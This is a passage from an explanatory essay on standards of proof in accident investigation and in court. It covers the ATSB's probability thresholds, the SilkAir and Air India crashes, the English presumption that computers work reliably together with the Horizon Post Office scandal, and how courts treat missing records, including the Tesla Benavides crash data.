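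| The log has a 90-second gap | A display crash could have caused it, and so could a busy server | Unsure |

This misreading fails the existence test, so investigators should write that they had too little evidence to tell whether it happened. They should not call it "unlikely", because the ATSB told them not to use low-probability words to express a lack of evidence. The same applies to the wrong display.

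The ATSB does not publish the tables, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to dispute a finding. Their contents are supposed to appear in the analysis section of the report.

The importance test also weakens part of the argument for making findings on probability. A hospital can add a dose alarm to prevent the next overdose without deciding whether the pharmacist or the screen was wrong. But the ATSB often met organisations that saw no need to fix something that had not directly contributed to an accident, so a finding of contribution made them more likely to act. This is a good reason to accept a modest standard of proof for a finding about a missing alarm, but a weaker reason to accept one for a finding about a person's mistake, because the organisation has less to fix.

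### Judging one link at a time

Suppose a first mate who is tired because of the shift roster makes a mistake, and the ship runs aground. Courts and most safety bodies ask whether a better roster would probably have prevented the grounding. The ATSB instead asked separately whether the roster probably caused the tiredness, whether the tiredness probably led to the mistake, and whether the mistake probably led to the grounding. If every answer was yes, the roster counted as a contributing factor.

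The two methods can give different answers. Take a chain with three links at the hospital. A bad rota makes the pharmacist tired, tiredness keeps the pharmacist from noticing that the dose is above the maximum on the patient's chart, and the failure to notice lets the overdose through. Investigators put each link at 70 per cent, so each passes the 66 per cent test and the rota goes into the report. But the probability that the whole chain holds is

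0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34 per cent. There is only about a one-in-three chance that a better rota would have prevented the overdose, and a court using the balance of probabilities would reject the rota as a cause.

The calculation assumes that the rota could have harmed the patient only through this chain, and that every link was needed. If the rota had also left nobody free to make a second check, it could have contributed by another route, and the true figure would be higher. The calculation also assumes that each 70 per cent is the probability of that link given that the earlier ones held, so the figures can be multiplied. If each link were 90 per cent likely, the result would be about 73 per cent.

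The ATSB did a similar calculation for two links and got 45 per cent. It accepted that, for a remote factor, investigators might be able to say only that the accident "may" not have happened without it. Andrew Hopkins, who has used the method on industrial disasters, calls such factors causes "only in a relatively weak sense". The ATSB accepted this weakness because the most useful changes are often the hardest to connect to a particular accident. For example, a new rota policy could protect every patient in the hospital, whereas retraining one pharmacist protects only that pharmacist's patients.

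The method is also fairer to operators than it first looks. An action immediately before the accident is connected to it by only one link, but that link must be more than 66 per cent likely, a stricter standard than a civil court applies. The weaker connections are mostly those of managers and regulators. However, a report gives the pharmacist's action and the rota the same label, so readers may not realise how differently the two are connected to the harm.

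After the Lockhart River crash, the head of CASA publicly denied that the regulator had caused the errors on the flight deck, which the ATSB had not claimed. The ATSB had found that weaknesses in CASA's oversight contributed to its missing problems in the airline's safety management, and it had connected those problems to the crew through several further links. If an aviation regulator could misread this finding as blame for the crew's errors, a patient's family could easily misread a similar finding about a hospital.

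### Stronger evidence for graver findings

The Lockhart River coroner also wanted the ATSB to follow *Briginshaw*. In that case Justice Dixon said a tribunal deciding whether an allegation is proved should consider how serious the allegation is, how unlikely the event is in itself, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. He also thought the tribunal had to be actually persuaded that the event happened, and that a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities" was not enough. Australia's High Court explained in 1992 that the civil standard stays the same in serious cases, but the strength of the evidence needed to meet it may vary.

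The ATSB already applied part of *Briginshaw*. Its investigators were more cautious about any factor with no known history, and they considered seriousness and consequences in extreme cases such as suicide, sabotage or perhaps gross negligence. It declined to go further, partly because doing so would bias its statistics. Suppose two pharmacists make the same misreading, and one patient dies while a nurse catches the other dose in time. Under *Briginshaw*, the fatal misreading would need better evidence than the harmless one. Over many cases, investigators would record fewer misreadings in fatal accidents than occurred, and might conclude that misreadings were less dangerous than they are. They would also undercount deliberate shortcuts compared with honest slips, and human actions compared with technical faults.

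Judging seriousness would also have complicated the analysis, and a stricter approach would have left some hazards unreported. But the bureau also relied on Australian law, which keeps its reports out of civil and criminal proceedings and keeps individuals' names out of the reports. It therefore expected its findings to do people less harm than a court's would.

A hospital or an AI company that borrowed the 66 per cent standard might have neither reason to keep it fixed. It may investigate too few similar incidents for trends to matter, and its report might go straight to the pharmacist's manager. The case for requiring better evidence before making a damaging finding is then much stronger.

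### SilkAir 185

The crash of SilkAir Flight 185 was an unusually hard case for probable-cause findings, because one safety body proposed as the probable cause that a pilot had crashed the aircraft on purpose. The Boeing 737 was flying from Jakarta to Singapore in good weather on 19 December 1997 when it dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Neither flight recorder captured the dive, because the cockpit voice recorder had stopped almost seven minutes before the last radar reading at cruising height, and the flight data recorder had stopped 42 seconds before that reading.

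Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in December 2000 that it could not determine the cause. Investigators had recovered 73 per cent of the wreckage, and not all of that was usable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, disagreed in a letter to the Indonesians. It ruled out mechanical failure and thought that a pilot, more likely the captain, had probably disconnected the voice recorder, held the nose down and made no attempt to recover. Singapore's police investigated the crew's lives and found no evidence of suicidal tendencies or a motive.

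The relatives of six of the dead sued SilkAir in Singapore. International conventions on air travel limited the airline's liability to about US$10,000 or US$20,000 per passenger, depending on the ticket, unless the families could prove wilful misconduct or a similar degree of recklessness. They therefore needed the pilots to be at fault. In *Clarke Beryl Claire and Others v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2002), the Singapore Court of Appeal dismissed their claim.

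The court thought the families had misunderstood what they had to prove. They had tried to show that a deliberate crash was more probable than the airline's explanations, such as an electrical failure or an emergency descent that went wrong. But they carried the burden of proof, so they had to show that the crash was more probably deliberate than not, and the airline did not have to prove anything. The judges also said that particularly serious allegations required a higher degree of probability, a view that the House of Lords rejected for English law in *In re B* six years later.

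The higher standard does not seem to have decided the case. The Singapore Court of Appeal said that nobody could conclude "even on a balance of probabilities" that the pilots' use of the controls had caused the crash. Most of the judgment is about the quality of the evidence:

- **The radar data.** The families' experts used it to calculate a dive so steep that it had to be deliberate. Boeing and the NTSB had corrected the data without explaining how, and the corrected version had the aircraft exceeding the speed of sound, which it was not designed to do.
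- **The engines.** The wreckage showed high power. One of the families' experts took this as a sign that a pilot had driven the aircraft down. The airline's expert thought that a pilot could have opened the throttles to pull out of the dive.
- **The voice recorder.** Six months earlier the captain had cut the power to a voice recorder on another flight. The court pointed out that he had told his co-pilot beforehand and had wanted to preserve a recording. The airline's expert suggested a progressive power failure, which the court thought no less likely than sabotage.

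The judges were perhaps too sceptical about the dive. They said the families had not proved a steep descent, but the times and heights in their own judgment show that the aircraft fell 15,500 feet in 32 seconds, more than ten times the normal rate of descent. These figures do not show whether anyone intended the dive.

In 2004 a Los Angeles jury reached a third result, finding that a defective valve in the rudder controls had caused the crash. It ordered the valve's manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay three families about $44 million. The jury applied the ordinary civil standard, as the Singapore trial judge had, so the standard of proof cannot explain why the jury found a technical fault when the judge had found mechanical failure unproved. The jury heard a different case against a different defendant, and American law kept the NTSB's conclusions out of the trial. The appeal judges in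 Singapore called those same conclusions the "only plank" in the families' argument there.

The two safety bodies are harder to compare. They had largely the same evidence. The Indonesians may have wanted more certainty before naming a cause, but they may also have trusted the evidence less. A stated threshold would have helped outsiders tell these explanations apart. If both bodies had worked to 66 per cent, they would at least have had to argue about whether the radar data and the recorders, which had stopped, were enough to meet it. Overall, the SilkAir results differed more because of the evidence and who bore the burden of proof than because of how high the standard was.

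### Air India 171

Investigators have far better records of the Air India crash of 12 June 2025, but a similar dispute has arisen. Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed about half a minute after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) recounts that the fuel control switches moved to "cutoff", the engines lost power, and the aircraft was too low by the time the crew tried to restart them. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

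The preliminary report did not name a cause or say who or what had moved the switches, and many people drew their own conclusions. Some took the exchange as evidence that one of the pilots had moved them. Others suspected the aircraft. The Week's *Die another day* (2026) described allegations that outside influence had shifted blame towards the pilots, along with long-standing worries about the 787's computer systems. Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* reports that a pilots' body opposed releasing any further interim findings because it expected more confusion.

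In July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism that is meant to stop the fuel control switches from moving by accident (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). They were still examining the thrust control module, the cockpit unit that contains the switches. A sound lock makes it less likely that an accidental knock moved the switches, but it does not show who moved them or exclude every electrical fault.

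The captain's father is among those asking India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. At a hearing in July, the government agreed that the Federation of Indian Pilots could send material to the investigators (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). The federation wanted them to consider an American firm's findings (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026). The AAIB has said that the law absolutely forbids it to release the cockpit recordings to the public or an outside committee. The ban may encourage crews to speak freely, but it prevents the family from checking the most important evidence against the captain.

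The investigators missed the usual twelve-month target for a final report, and then an October date the government had given the court. Mehta reports in *Air India AI 171 Crash* that on 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told the judges the investigation was nearly over and asked for another two to three weeks. There was still no public finding that either a pilot or a system fault had caused the crash.

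### Whether readers can separate cause from blame

Critics of probable-cause findings doubt that the public will read them as neutral. The American study that the ATSB quotes found that the public and the media blame anyone named as a cause of an accident. The SilkAir pilots had died and could not reply to the NTSB's letter, and six families based a lawsuit on it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for air accident investigations, has told investigators to word causes so as to minimise any suggestion of blame, but not to withhold a cause "merely because blame or liability might be inferred". The ATSB avoided the word "cause" to discourage readers from inferring blame or liability. It also thought that judging each link between factors separately made its findings less useful to lawyers, because a court would have to answer a different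 question.

CASA's reaction to the Lockhart River report suggests that new terms are of limited help. Air India shows that withholding a probable cause would not solve the problem either. The preliminary report blamed nobody, but the facts about the switches were enough to start the argument. Unless investigators are willing to keep such facts secret for more than a year, which would delay any repairs that depend on them, some readers will draw their own conclusions. Investigators who state a probability and list the alternatives they have not ruled out at least give those readers a better basis for judgment.

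Investigators can also look for findings that hold under every explanation they haven't ruled out. They may never learn whether the pharmacist's screen showed 5 or 50 milligrams. But a system that refused any order above the maximum on the patient's chart would have stopped the 50-milligram dose either way, so they could say with some confidence that the missing limit contributed to the overdose. The hospital could then add the limit straight away, without a finding that the pharmacist misread the screen.

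## The view that a computer may be presumed to have worked

The hospital can add a dose limit without deciding whether the screen showed 5 or 50, but a court trying the pharmacist would have to decide. Under the law of England and Wales, a criminal court would start by presuming that the computer had worked correctly. The officers who blamed the Chinook pilots assumed much the same about the helicopter, although their own rules did not allow it.

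The presumption saves courts a lot of work, and in most trials it probably does no harm. It also helped the Post Office use accounts from faulty software to convict hundreds of people who ran its branches. By 2026 ministers and their critics agreed that the presumption was a problem, but they still disagreed about what should replace it.

### From section 69 to the presumption

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer document as evidence of a fact to show first that the computer was sound. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on changing the law, reproduces the test. There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The computer also had to have been "operating properly"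 at all material times, or any problem had to be one that did not affect the document.

Lawyers were wary of computer documents because they considered such documents hearsay, meaning evidence from someone with no direct knowledge of the facts. As computers spread, prosecutors had to prove that more and more machines were working properly, and they found this burdensome. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, reports that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69, which imposed this requirement, served "no useful purpose". It recommended repealing the section without a replacement, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts relied on a judge-made common law rule that mechanical instruments were presumed to be in order unless there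 was evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission expected "mechanical instruments" to include computers.

The Law Commission worried about how a defendant could produce evidence of a malfunction "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts should require very little evidence from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more. Once the defendant had produced that evidence, the prosecution would have to prove to the criminal standard that the computer was reliable. The Law Commission believed that courts would not convict people merely for failing to produce evidence they could not obtain.

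In principle, the presumption is weak. It settles whether the computer worked only when nobody has raised real doubt about it, and a defendant does not have to prove that the computer failed.

### Why courts want a presumption

Prosecutors now use computer evidence in almost every case, and most of it is routine. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in February 2026 in which Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, gave examples including text messages, emails, printouts from the driver licensing agency, GP records and lists of previous convictions. She feared that a general duty to prove computers reliable could bring the criminal courts to a standstill.

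Suppose a prosecutor in a burglary trial wants to use two text messages, a vehicle record and the defendant's criminal record. Under section 69, the prosecutor might need evidence about several computer systems, even if the defendant agreed that every document was accurate. The presumption avoids spending time on undisputed points. Two earlier ministers used the same argument against reform in 2024. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules for criminal courts, was also worried. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

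Section 69 also set a poor test. A large program always contains bugs, so a careful engineer could hardly swear that a bank's software was "operating properly" without a list of qualifications. A less careful engineer might sign the statement without checking. Even the critics at Bentham's Gaze, who want to end the presumption, think a yes-or-no test of whether a computer was working is unrealistic.

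These are good reasons not to demand proof in every case. They are weaker reasons for trusting a computer in a disputed case, because prosecutors do not pick cases at random from everything a computer produces. A system can easily be reliable in general and still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach a court. Suppose an accounting system handles a million monthly branch accounts and makes 100 errors, each time showing money missing when none is. Managers steal from 100 other branches, and the system correctly shows those losses. The system is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

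The same applies to the pharmacist. The hospital's system may almost always suggest a safe dose, but investigators are looking at this suggestion because a patient came to harm.

### How it worked against branch managers

The people who run many of Britain's post offices, known as sub-postmasters, had to use an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions. From 1999 it prosecuted hundreds of branch managers and employees for theft and fraud because Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts. The cases went roughly like this:

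1. Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch.
2. The Post Office charged the manager and used the Horizon figures as evidence.
3. The court presumed that Horizon had been working, so it took the shortfall to be real unless the manager had evidence to the contrary.
4. The useful evidence was in records of Horizon's errors, which the manager could not see. The manager had no way of noticing the bug from the branch either, and did not know which documents to ask for.
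5. Without evidence of a malfunction, the presumption stood, and the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable.

The presumption meant that the manager had to explain a loss that might never have happened, and could not blame the computer. It did not prove theft, because real money can also go missing through a mistake at the counter or because somebody else took it. Baroness Chakrabarti, the Labour peer who led the attempt to change the law, said that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. The Post Office still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it did not have to prove that any money was missing, which was one of the most important facts.

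Courts also required more evidence to rebut the presumption than the Law Commission had expected. If a manager's detailed account of unexplained losses had been enough, the Post Office would have had to prove Horizon reliable in most contested trials. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the branch managers, told peers that he had read transcripts in which judges dismissed such accounts out of hand. One transcript concerned June Tooby, a County Durham postmistress who defended herself in a case about an earlier Post Office system. She told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but he would not consider the possibility.

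It took a group lawsuit, *Bates v Post Office*, to expose the problem. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. According to Bentham's Gaze, his judgment also showed that such errors could be hard to identify and that branch managers could not easily observe their effects. The finding did not establish what happened in any particular branch, but where Horizon was the main evidence of a loss, the possibility of error was enough to leave a reasonable doubt.

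The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent an unprecedented number of convictions to the Court of Appeal. The minister Lord Stockwood told peers that more than 100 appeals had succeeded by the time Parliament passed a law to quash Horizon convictions as a group (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Baroness Brinton and Lord Stockwood*). By then many of the managers had served prison sentences, paid fines or lost property. Seema Misra was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

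### Whether disclosure was the deeper failure

The presumption might have done little damage if the Post Office had disclosed what it should have. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors have a continuing duty to disclose material that could undermine their case or help the defence. A reader who commented on the Bentham's Gaze note argued that the Post Office had failed badly in that duty, and that it had once suggested the material would be too difficult for the defendants to understand. Andrew Green, in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material*, argues that courts heard secret applications in which Post Office lawyers said that disclosing material about Horizon would be against the public interest.

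If the managers had received records of known errors, they would have had the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. Someone who takes this view can keep the presumption and concentrate on making prosecutors disclose more.

The presumption makes poor disclosure more likely. A prosecutor who can rely on Horizon without proving anything about it has little reason to look for its error records, and may not think them relevant. The defendant would have to ask for them, but a defendant who doesn't know how the system fails will not know what to request. Failing to disclose the records also doesn't weaken the prosecutor's case, because the computer is presumed reliable without them. If the prosecutor had to prove reliability, the lack of records could lose the case.

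Better disclosure would still help. In July 2026 the government published the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), its response to two reviews of disclosure. A note by the law firm Stone King, *modernising disclosure in criminal cases*, describes a pilot in which judges get more involved from the first Crown Court hearing. The pilot is for the most complex cases with the most material, so the prosecution of one branch manager over one set of accounts might have looked too simple to qualify.

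Nobody can disclose a record of a bug that has not been found. Software that has worked for years can fail in a new way, and the wrong figure may be the only trace of the failure. A court then needs evidence from outside the computer, such as a bank account showing where the missing money went.

### What section 69 did and didn't prevent

It is not clear that Parliament could have prevented the scandal by keeping section 69, but Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who also campaigned for the managers, traces Seema Misra's imprisonment to its repeal. He says the Post Office had asked for the repeal to make prosecutions easier.

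But section 69 did not protect everyone while it was in force. Lord Beamish told the February debate about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, before courts could rely on the presumption that replaced section 69. Nearly 30 years later, she had just received a letter telling her that her conviction had been overturned. It is unclear what the prosecution proved about the computer in her case, or whether anyone contested it. Still, a legal duty to show that a computer was working is of little use if the court accepts a confident assurance from the company that runs it.

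The same doubt applies to Capture, the Post Office's accounting system before Horizon. Lord Beamish described it in a March debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He said that branches ran Capture from floppy disks, not over a network like Horizon, that some of the disks were corrupted, and that the program itself was wrong. When he first raised the matter, the Post Office told him it had no information about the system, so campaigners reconstructed how it worked with help from people who had used it.

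Lord Beamish thought there were fewer than 30 Capture cases. The government agreed to pay compensation but wanted the Criminal Cases Review Commission to examine the convictions through the usual process. In February 2026 Lord Stockwood said that no court had yet overturned a Capture conviction. By the March debate the first case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Lord Beamish thought the Horizon cases had set a clear precedent and that the court should quash the Capture convictions too.

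The Capture cases might be harder to settle than the Horizon cases, because so few records survive. Evidence that Capture had bugs does not show that a bug caused the loss in a particular branch, and after three decades nobody may be able to show that it didn't. The missing records count against the people the Post Office accused if courts still presume that Capture was reliable, and against the Post Office if courts require proof that it was.

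### Proposals for replacing the presumption

Baroness Chakrabarti proposed two replacements for the presumption while the Lords considered the Victims and Courts Bill. Amendment 61, which peers debated on 11 February 2026, would have restored section 69. After Baroness Levitt objected that this was too broad, Chakrabarti proposed Amendment 21 on 10 March (the text is in Parallel Parliament). It would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable.

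Bentham's Gaze supports a two-stage process recommended by the barrister Paul Marshall and others. When someone has reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence that matters to the outcome, the parties first search for basic documents about the system, such as records of known bugs, audit reports and records of how its managers control changes. If the documents reveal problems or are inadequate, a closer examination follows.

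PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, suggests sorting systems into tiers, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, less for semi-automated technologies, and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also suggests shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses.

Suppose the patient in the pharmacist's case later died, and prosecutors charged the pharmacist. The proposals would then work out differently.

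| Rule | When someone must show that the system was reliable | Effect in the pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | After evidence that it may have malfunctioned | The pharmacist needs such evidence, but the log is missing the 90 seconds that matter |
| Section 69 | Whenever a party relies on a computer document | Prosecutors must show that the system was working, whether or not anyone disputes it |
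| Amendment 21 | After a challenge that the court considers reasonable | Prosecutors must satisfy the court if it thinks the gap in the log justifies a challenge |
| Two-stage process | After a reasonable challenge on an important point | The parties look for error and change records, with a fuller examination if these raise doubts |
| Tiers | Depends on the type of system | The AI model probably faces closer scrutiny than the display software |

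Amendment 21 deals with the cost objection better than section 69 does. In the burglary trial, the court would admit the text messages and the vehicle record unless the defence disputed them. But the amendment's second condition could recreate the old problem. A judge might decide that a branch manager with no evidence of a bug has no reasonable basis for challenging Horizon, even though the manager lacks evidence because the Post Office has the records. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the March debate how someone without access to a system could make a case against it. The amendment left that question to later rules of court, which would have had to provide a reasonable opportunity for challenge.

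It also left the standard of proof vague, because "reasonably satisfied" is not one of the three familiar standards. In a criminal trial, a judge might admit a computer record as reliable enough for the jury to consider, while the jury still had to decide whether it proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That can work if the jury understands that the judge, in admitting the record, has not decided that it is correct.

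The two-stage process helps someone without access the most, because the search happens before that person has to identify a particular bug. Its supporters say the search would not be onerous because any well-run system already has these documents. This is probably true of banks and large hospitals. A badly run system may not have them, but their absence would itself trigger the closer examination.

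Tiers direct the effort to the systems that are hardest to understand, which makes sense for AI. But simpler systems can also cause injustice, as the accounting software Horizon did. In the hospital, the AI model may have suggested 5 and a simple display program may have turned it into 50. In that case, a court that examined the model closely but presumed the display program had worked would miss the error.

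Baroness Levitt suggested another dividing line, saying she could see "a very different case" for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. This would have covered many Horizon prosecutions without affecting every trial that includes a text message. But it might not cover the pharmacist's case, because prosecutors would probably also rely on other evidence, such as the signed order, the long shift and an expert who says a competent pharmacist would have noticed the dose. That evidence would make the computer look less central, even if the case still depended on the screen having shown 5.

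### What other countries require

In the March debate Lord Arbuthnot, who supports reform, answered the warning about a standstill by summarising a letter in which Baroness Levitt had compared the rules in other countries. According to his summary, French courts require digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, German courts require systems to have met formal test protocols before anyone relies on their output, and India requires evidence to go through a strict statutory process of authentication. He argued that all three countries are stricter than England and that their criminal courts have not come to a standstill.

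That is useful evidence against the strongest version of the government's argument, but the three requirements address different problems. Authentication shows that a document is genuine and unaltered, yet an authentic Horizon printout could still contain a false shortfall. The German approach is more relevant because it concerns whether the system works, but a system can pass a test and later fail under conditions the testers did not try. A short summary of foreign law also does not show how often defendants use these protections or how much they cost. A stricter rule would probably be workable in England, but the comparison does not show which rule would have protected the branch managers.

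### Where English law stands

From January to April 2025, the government sought evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Ten months after the call for evidence closed, Baroness Levitt told peers that officials were still evaluating the responses. She accepted that the presumption could create an enormous obstacle for defendants. Lord Thomas, a former senior judge, saw no excuse for the delay. He noted that civil courts had moved quickly to deal with lawyers who cited cases invented by AI.

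By March there was broad support for change. In the debate published on Parallel Parliament, the Liberal Democrats backed Amendment 21, and Lord Keen said for the Conservatives that the need to remove the presumption was now clear. Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment, as she had withdrawn Amendment 61 in February. After meeting Levitt, Lord Arbuthnot believed that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, although he said this would leave in place "the absurdity" of holding computer evidence reliable.

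On 1 May, the Rule Committee considered draft rules for cases in which hearsay and direct evidence come from the same computer system. Its agenda describes the rules as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". A single Horizon printout may contain both figures that a branch manager typed in and totals that Horizon calculated, which are different sorts of evidence. Making prosecutors separate the two could expose some weak evidence, but it would not by itself require them to prove that the calculation was right.

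The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, but only so that ministers could consult the peers who had taken part in the debates. At its next meeting, on 12 June, members signed a set of amending rules, published as the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*. Most of the rules came into force on 5 October. They did not change Part 20, which covers hearsay.

Rules of procedure may also be the wrong way to abolish the presumption. At the June meeting the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is part of the common law too. New rules could make it easier to challenge computer evidence, but a court might still start by assuming the computer had worked.

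All this concerns criminal trials. Lord Arbuthnot also asked the minister to look at the civil rules, under which similar problems arise when customers dispute payments with their banks. The pharmacist might face a civil claim instead of a prosecution, and under some newer rules on defective products, the product in a civil claim can be presumed defective rather than working.

### When the computer is an AI model

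The government's call for evidence proposed to reform only the rules on evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI. The reform would leave out material that a device captures or records, such as photographs, text messages and, more surprisingly, breathalyser readings. The examples of evidence it would cover include automated reports based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices, which are similar to the evidence in the pharmacist's case.

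The boundary between what software generates and what a device records could still cause trouble. Software generated the suggested dose, but the activity log is arguably a device record. Courts might therefore go on presuming the log reliable, although the software that writes a log can have bugs like any other.

AI also weakens the link between a working computer and a correct answer. Accounting software that works properly will almost always add up a column of figures correctly. But facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored images and reports likely matches, can produce some false matches while working exactly as its makers designed it. One peer in the February debate described shops that had accused people after the software wrongly matched them to a watch list, and had then treated it as infallible. The software may not have malfunctioned in those cases.

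If the hospital's system used the standard adult dose because kidney results were missing, a court could presume that the system worked and still have no reason to think the screen showed 5. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the government that AI should have an extra layer of certification against international standards. Certification might give a court more reason to trust the system in general, but it would not establish what the system did with this patient's record. The court would need to know how the system treats missing results to establish that, and the people who could explain it work for the hospital or its supplier.

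## The view that whoever controls the system and its records should carry the burden

Neither the patient who received the 50-milligram dose nor the pharmacist has access to the hospital's software. The supplier decided what the system would log, the hospital decided how long to keep the logs, and probably only their staff know why 90 seconds are missing. Some lawyers and lawmakers think a party that controls the system or its records should lose if such a gap leaves the cause in doubt. This is almost the opposite of presuming that the computer worked. The European Union has adopted a limited version of the idea for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026.

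### When a gap should count against the company

The argument is partly about access to information. Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, an article on the new EU rules, points out that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them, which has long hindered claims over sophisticated technology. The Horizon managers had the same difficulty because they could not see the error records they needed.

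Putting the burden on the supplier also changes its incentives. A supplier protected by an incomplete log can save on storage and reduce its liability by recording less. It has a reason to record the figure that actually appeared on the screen if gaps count against it. Good records can also clear a company. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a car hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

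It is fair to count a missing record against a party only if that party could have kept it at a reasonable cost and had reason to think someone would need it. The record must also bear on the disputed question, and the other side must have no other way to get the information. If the hospital, worried about confidentiality, had told the supplier to store nothing, it would be unfair to blame the supplier for the missing record, although the patient might reasonably blame the hospital.

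The reason for the gap matters too. Suppose the other evidence makes it equally likely that the screen showed 5 or 50, and someone at the supplier hears about the overdose and deliberately deletes the 90 seconds of records. People rarely destroy records that would clear them. If suppliers would delete a damaging record in 50 per cent of such cases and a helpful one in only 5 per cent, the deletion raises the odds that the screen showed 50 from even to ten to one, or about 91 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would also make 50 the more likely reading.

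Careless loss is different because it destroys helpful and damaging records alike. If a technician wipes the wrong disk, the odds stay even. A court might still make the supplier pay for the uncertainty its carelessness created, but it would be deciding who should bear the loss, and would know no more about the screen than before.

The same is true if nobody ever made the record, because the supplier chose what to log long before this patient arrived. Yet this kind of gap may matter most for AI. If courts penalise companies only for losing records, a company is safest if it makes none. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying which records a company must make, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and treating a missing record as a breach.

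### Lost evidence in American courts

American courts can respond to lost evidence with an adverse inference. The judge tells the jurors that they may, or must, assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. If the evidence was electronic, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure controls what a federal court can do, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in a case about a Walmart truck. A judge has to work through several questions:

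1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable?
2. Did it lose the information by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is there no other way to restore or replace it?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, but nothing stronger than that requires.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge order an adverse inference, or end the case in the other side's favour.

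The requirement of intent fits the arithmetic above, because only deliberate destruction is good evidence of what a record contained. But it leaves many gaps in the records without a remedy. If the supplier routinely deletes logs after 30 days and nobody mentions the overdose until the sixth week, the supplier has probably broken no duty. The rule also doesn't help with records that nobody made.

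Courts can be just as cautious about penalising a party for losing an object. In *Weber v. Carnival Corporation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to penalise a cruise line for losing a chair involved in a passenger's accident. Carnival had a policy of keeping such items and blamed the loss on a "disconnect" between its security and housekeeping teams. The passenger had not shown that Carnival acted in bad faith, or that he needed the chair to make a basic case.

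### The missing Tesla data

An injured person may struggle even to find out whether a record exists, as happened in *Benavides v Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

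After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a package of data, which engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Angulo and Benavides Leon's family tried to get the package, starting in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers under two identification numbers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already produced all its log data.

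That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs' hacker opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found the package, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

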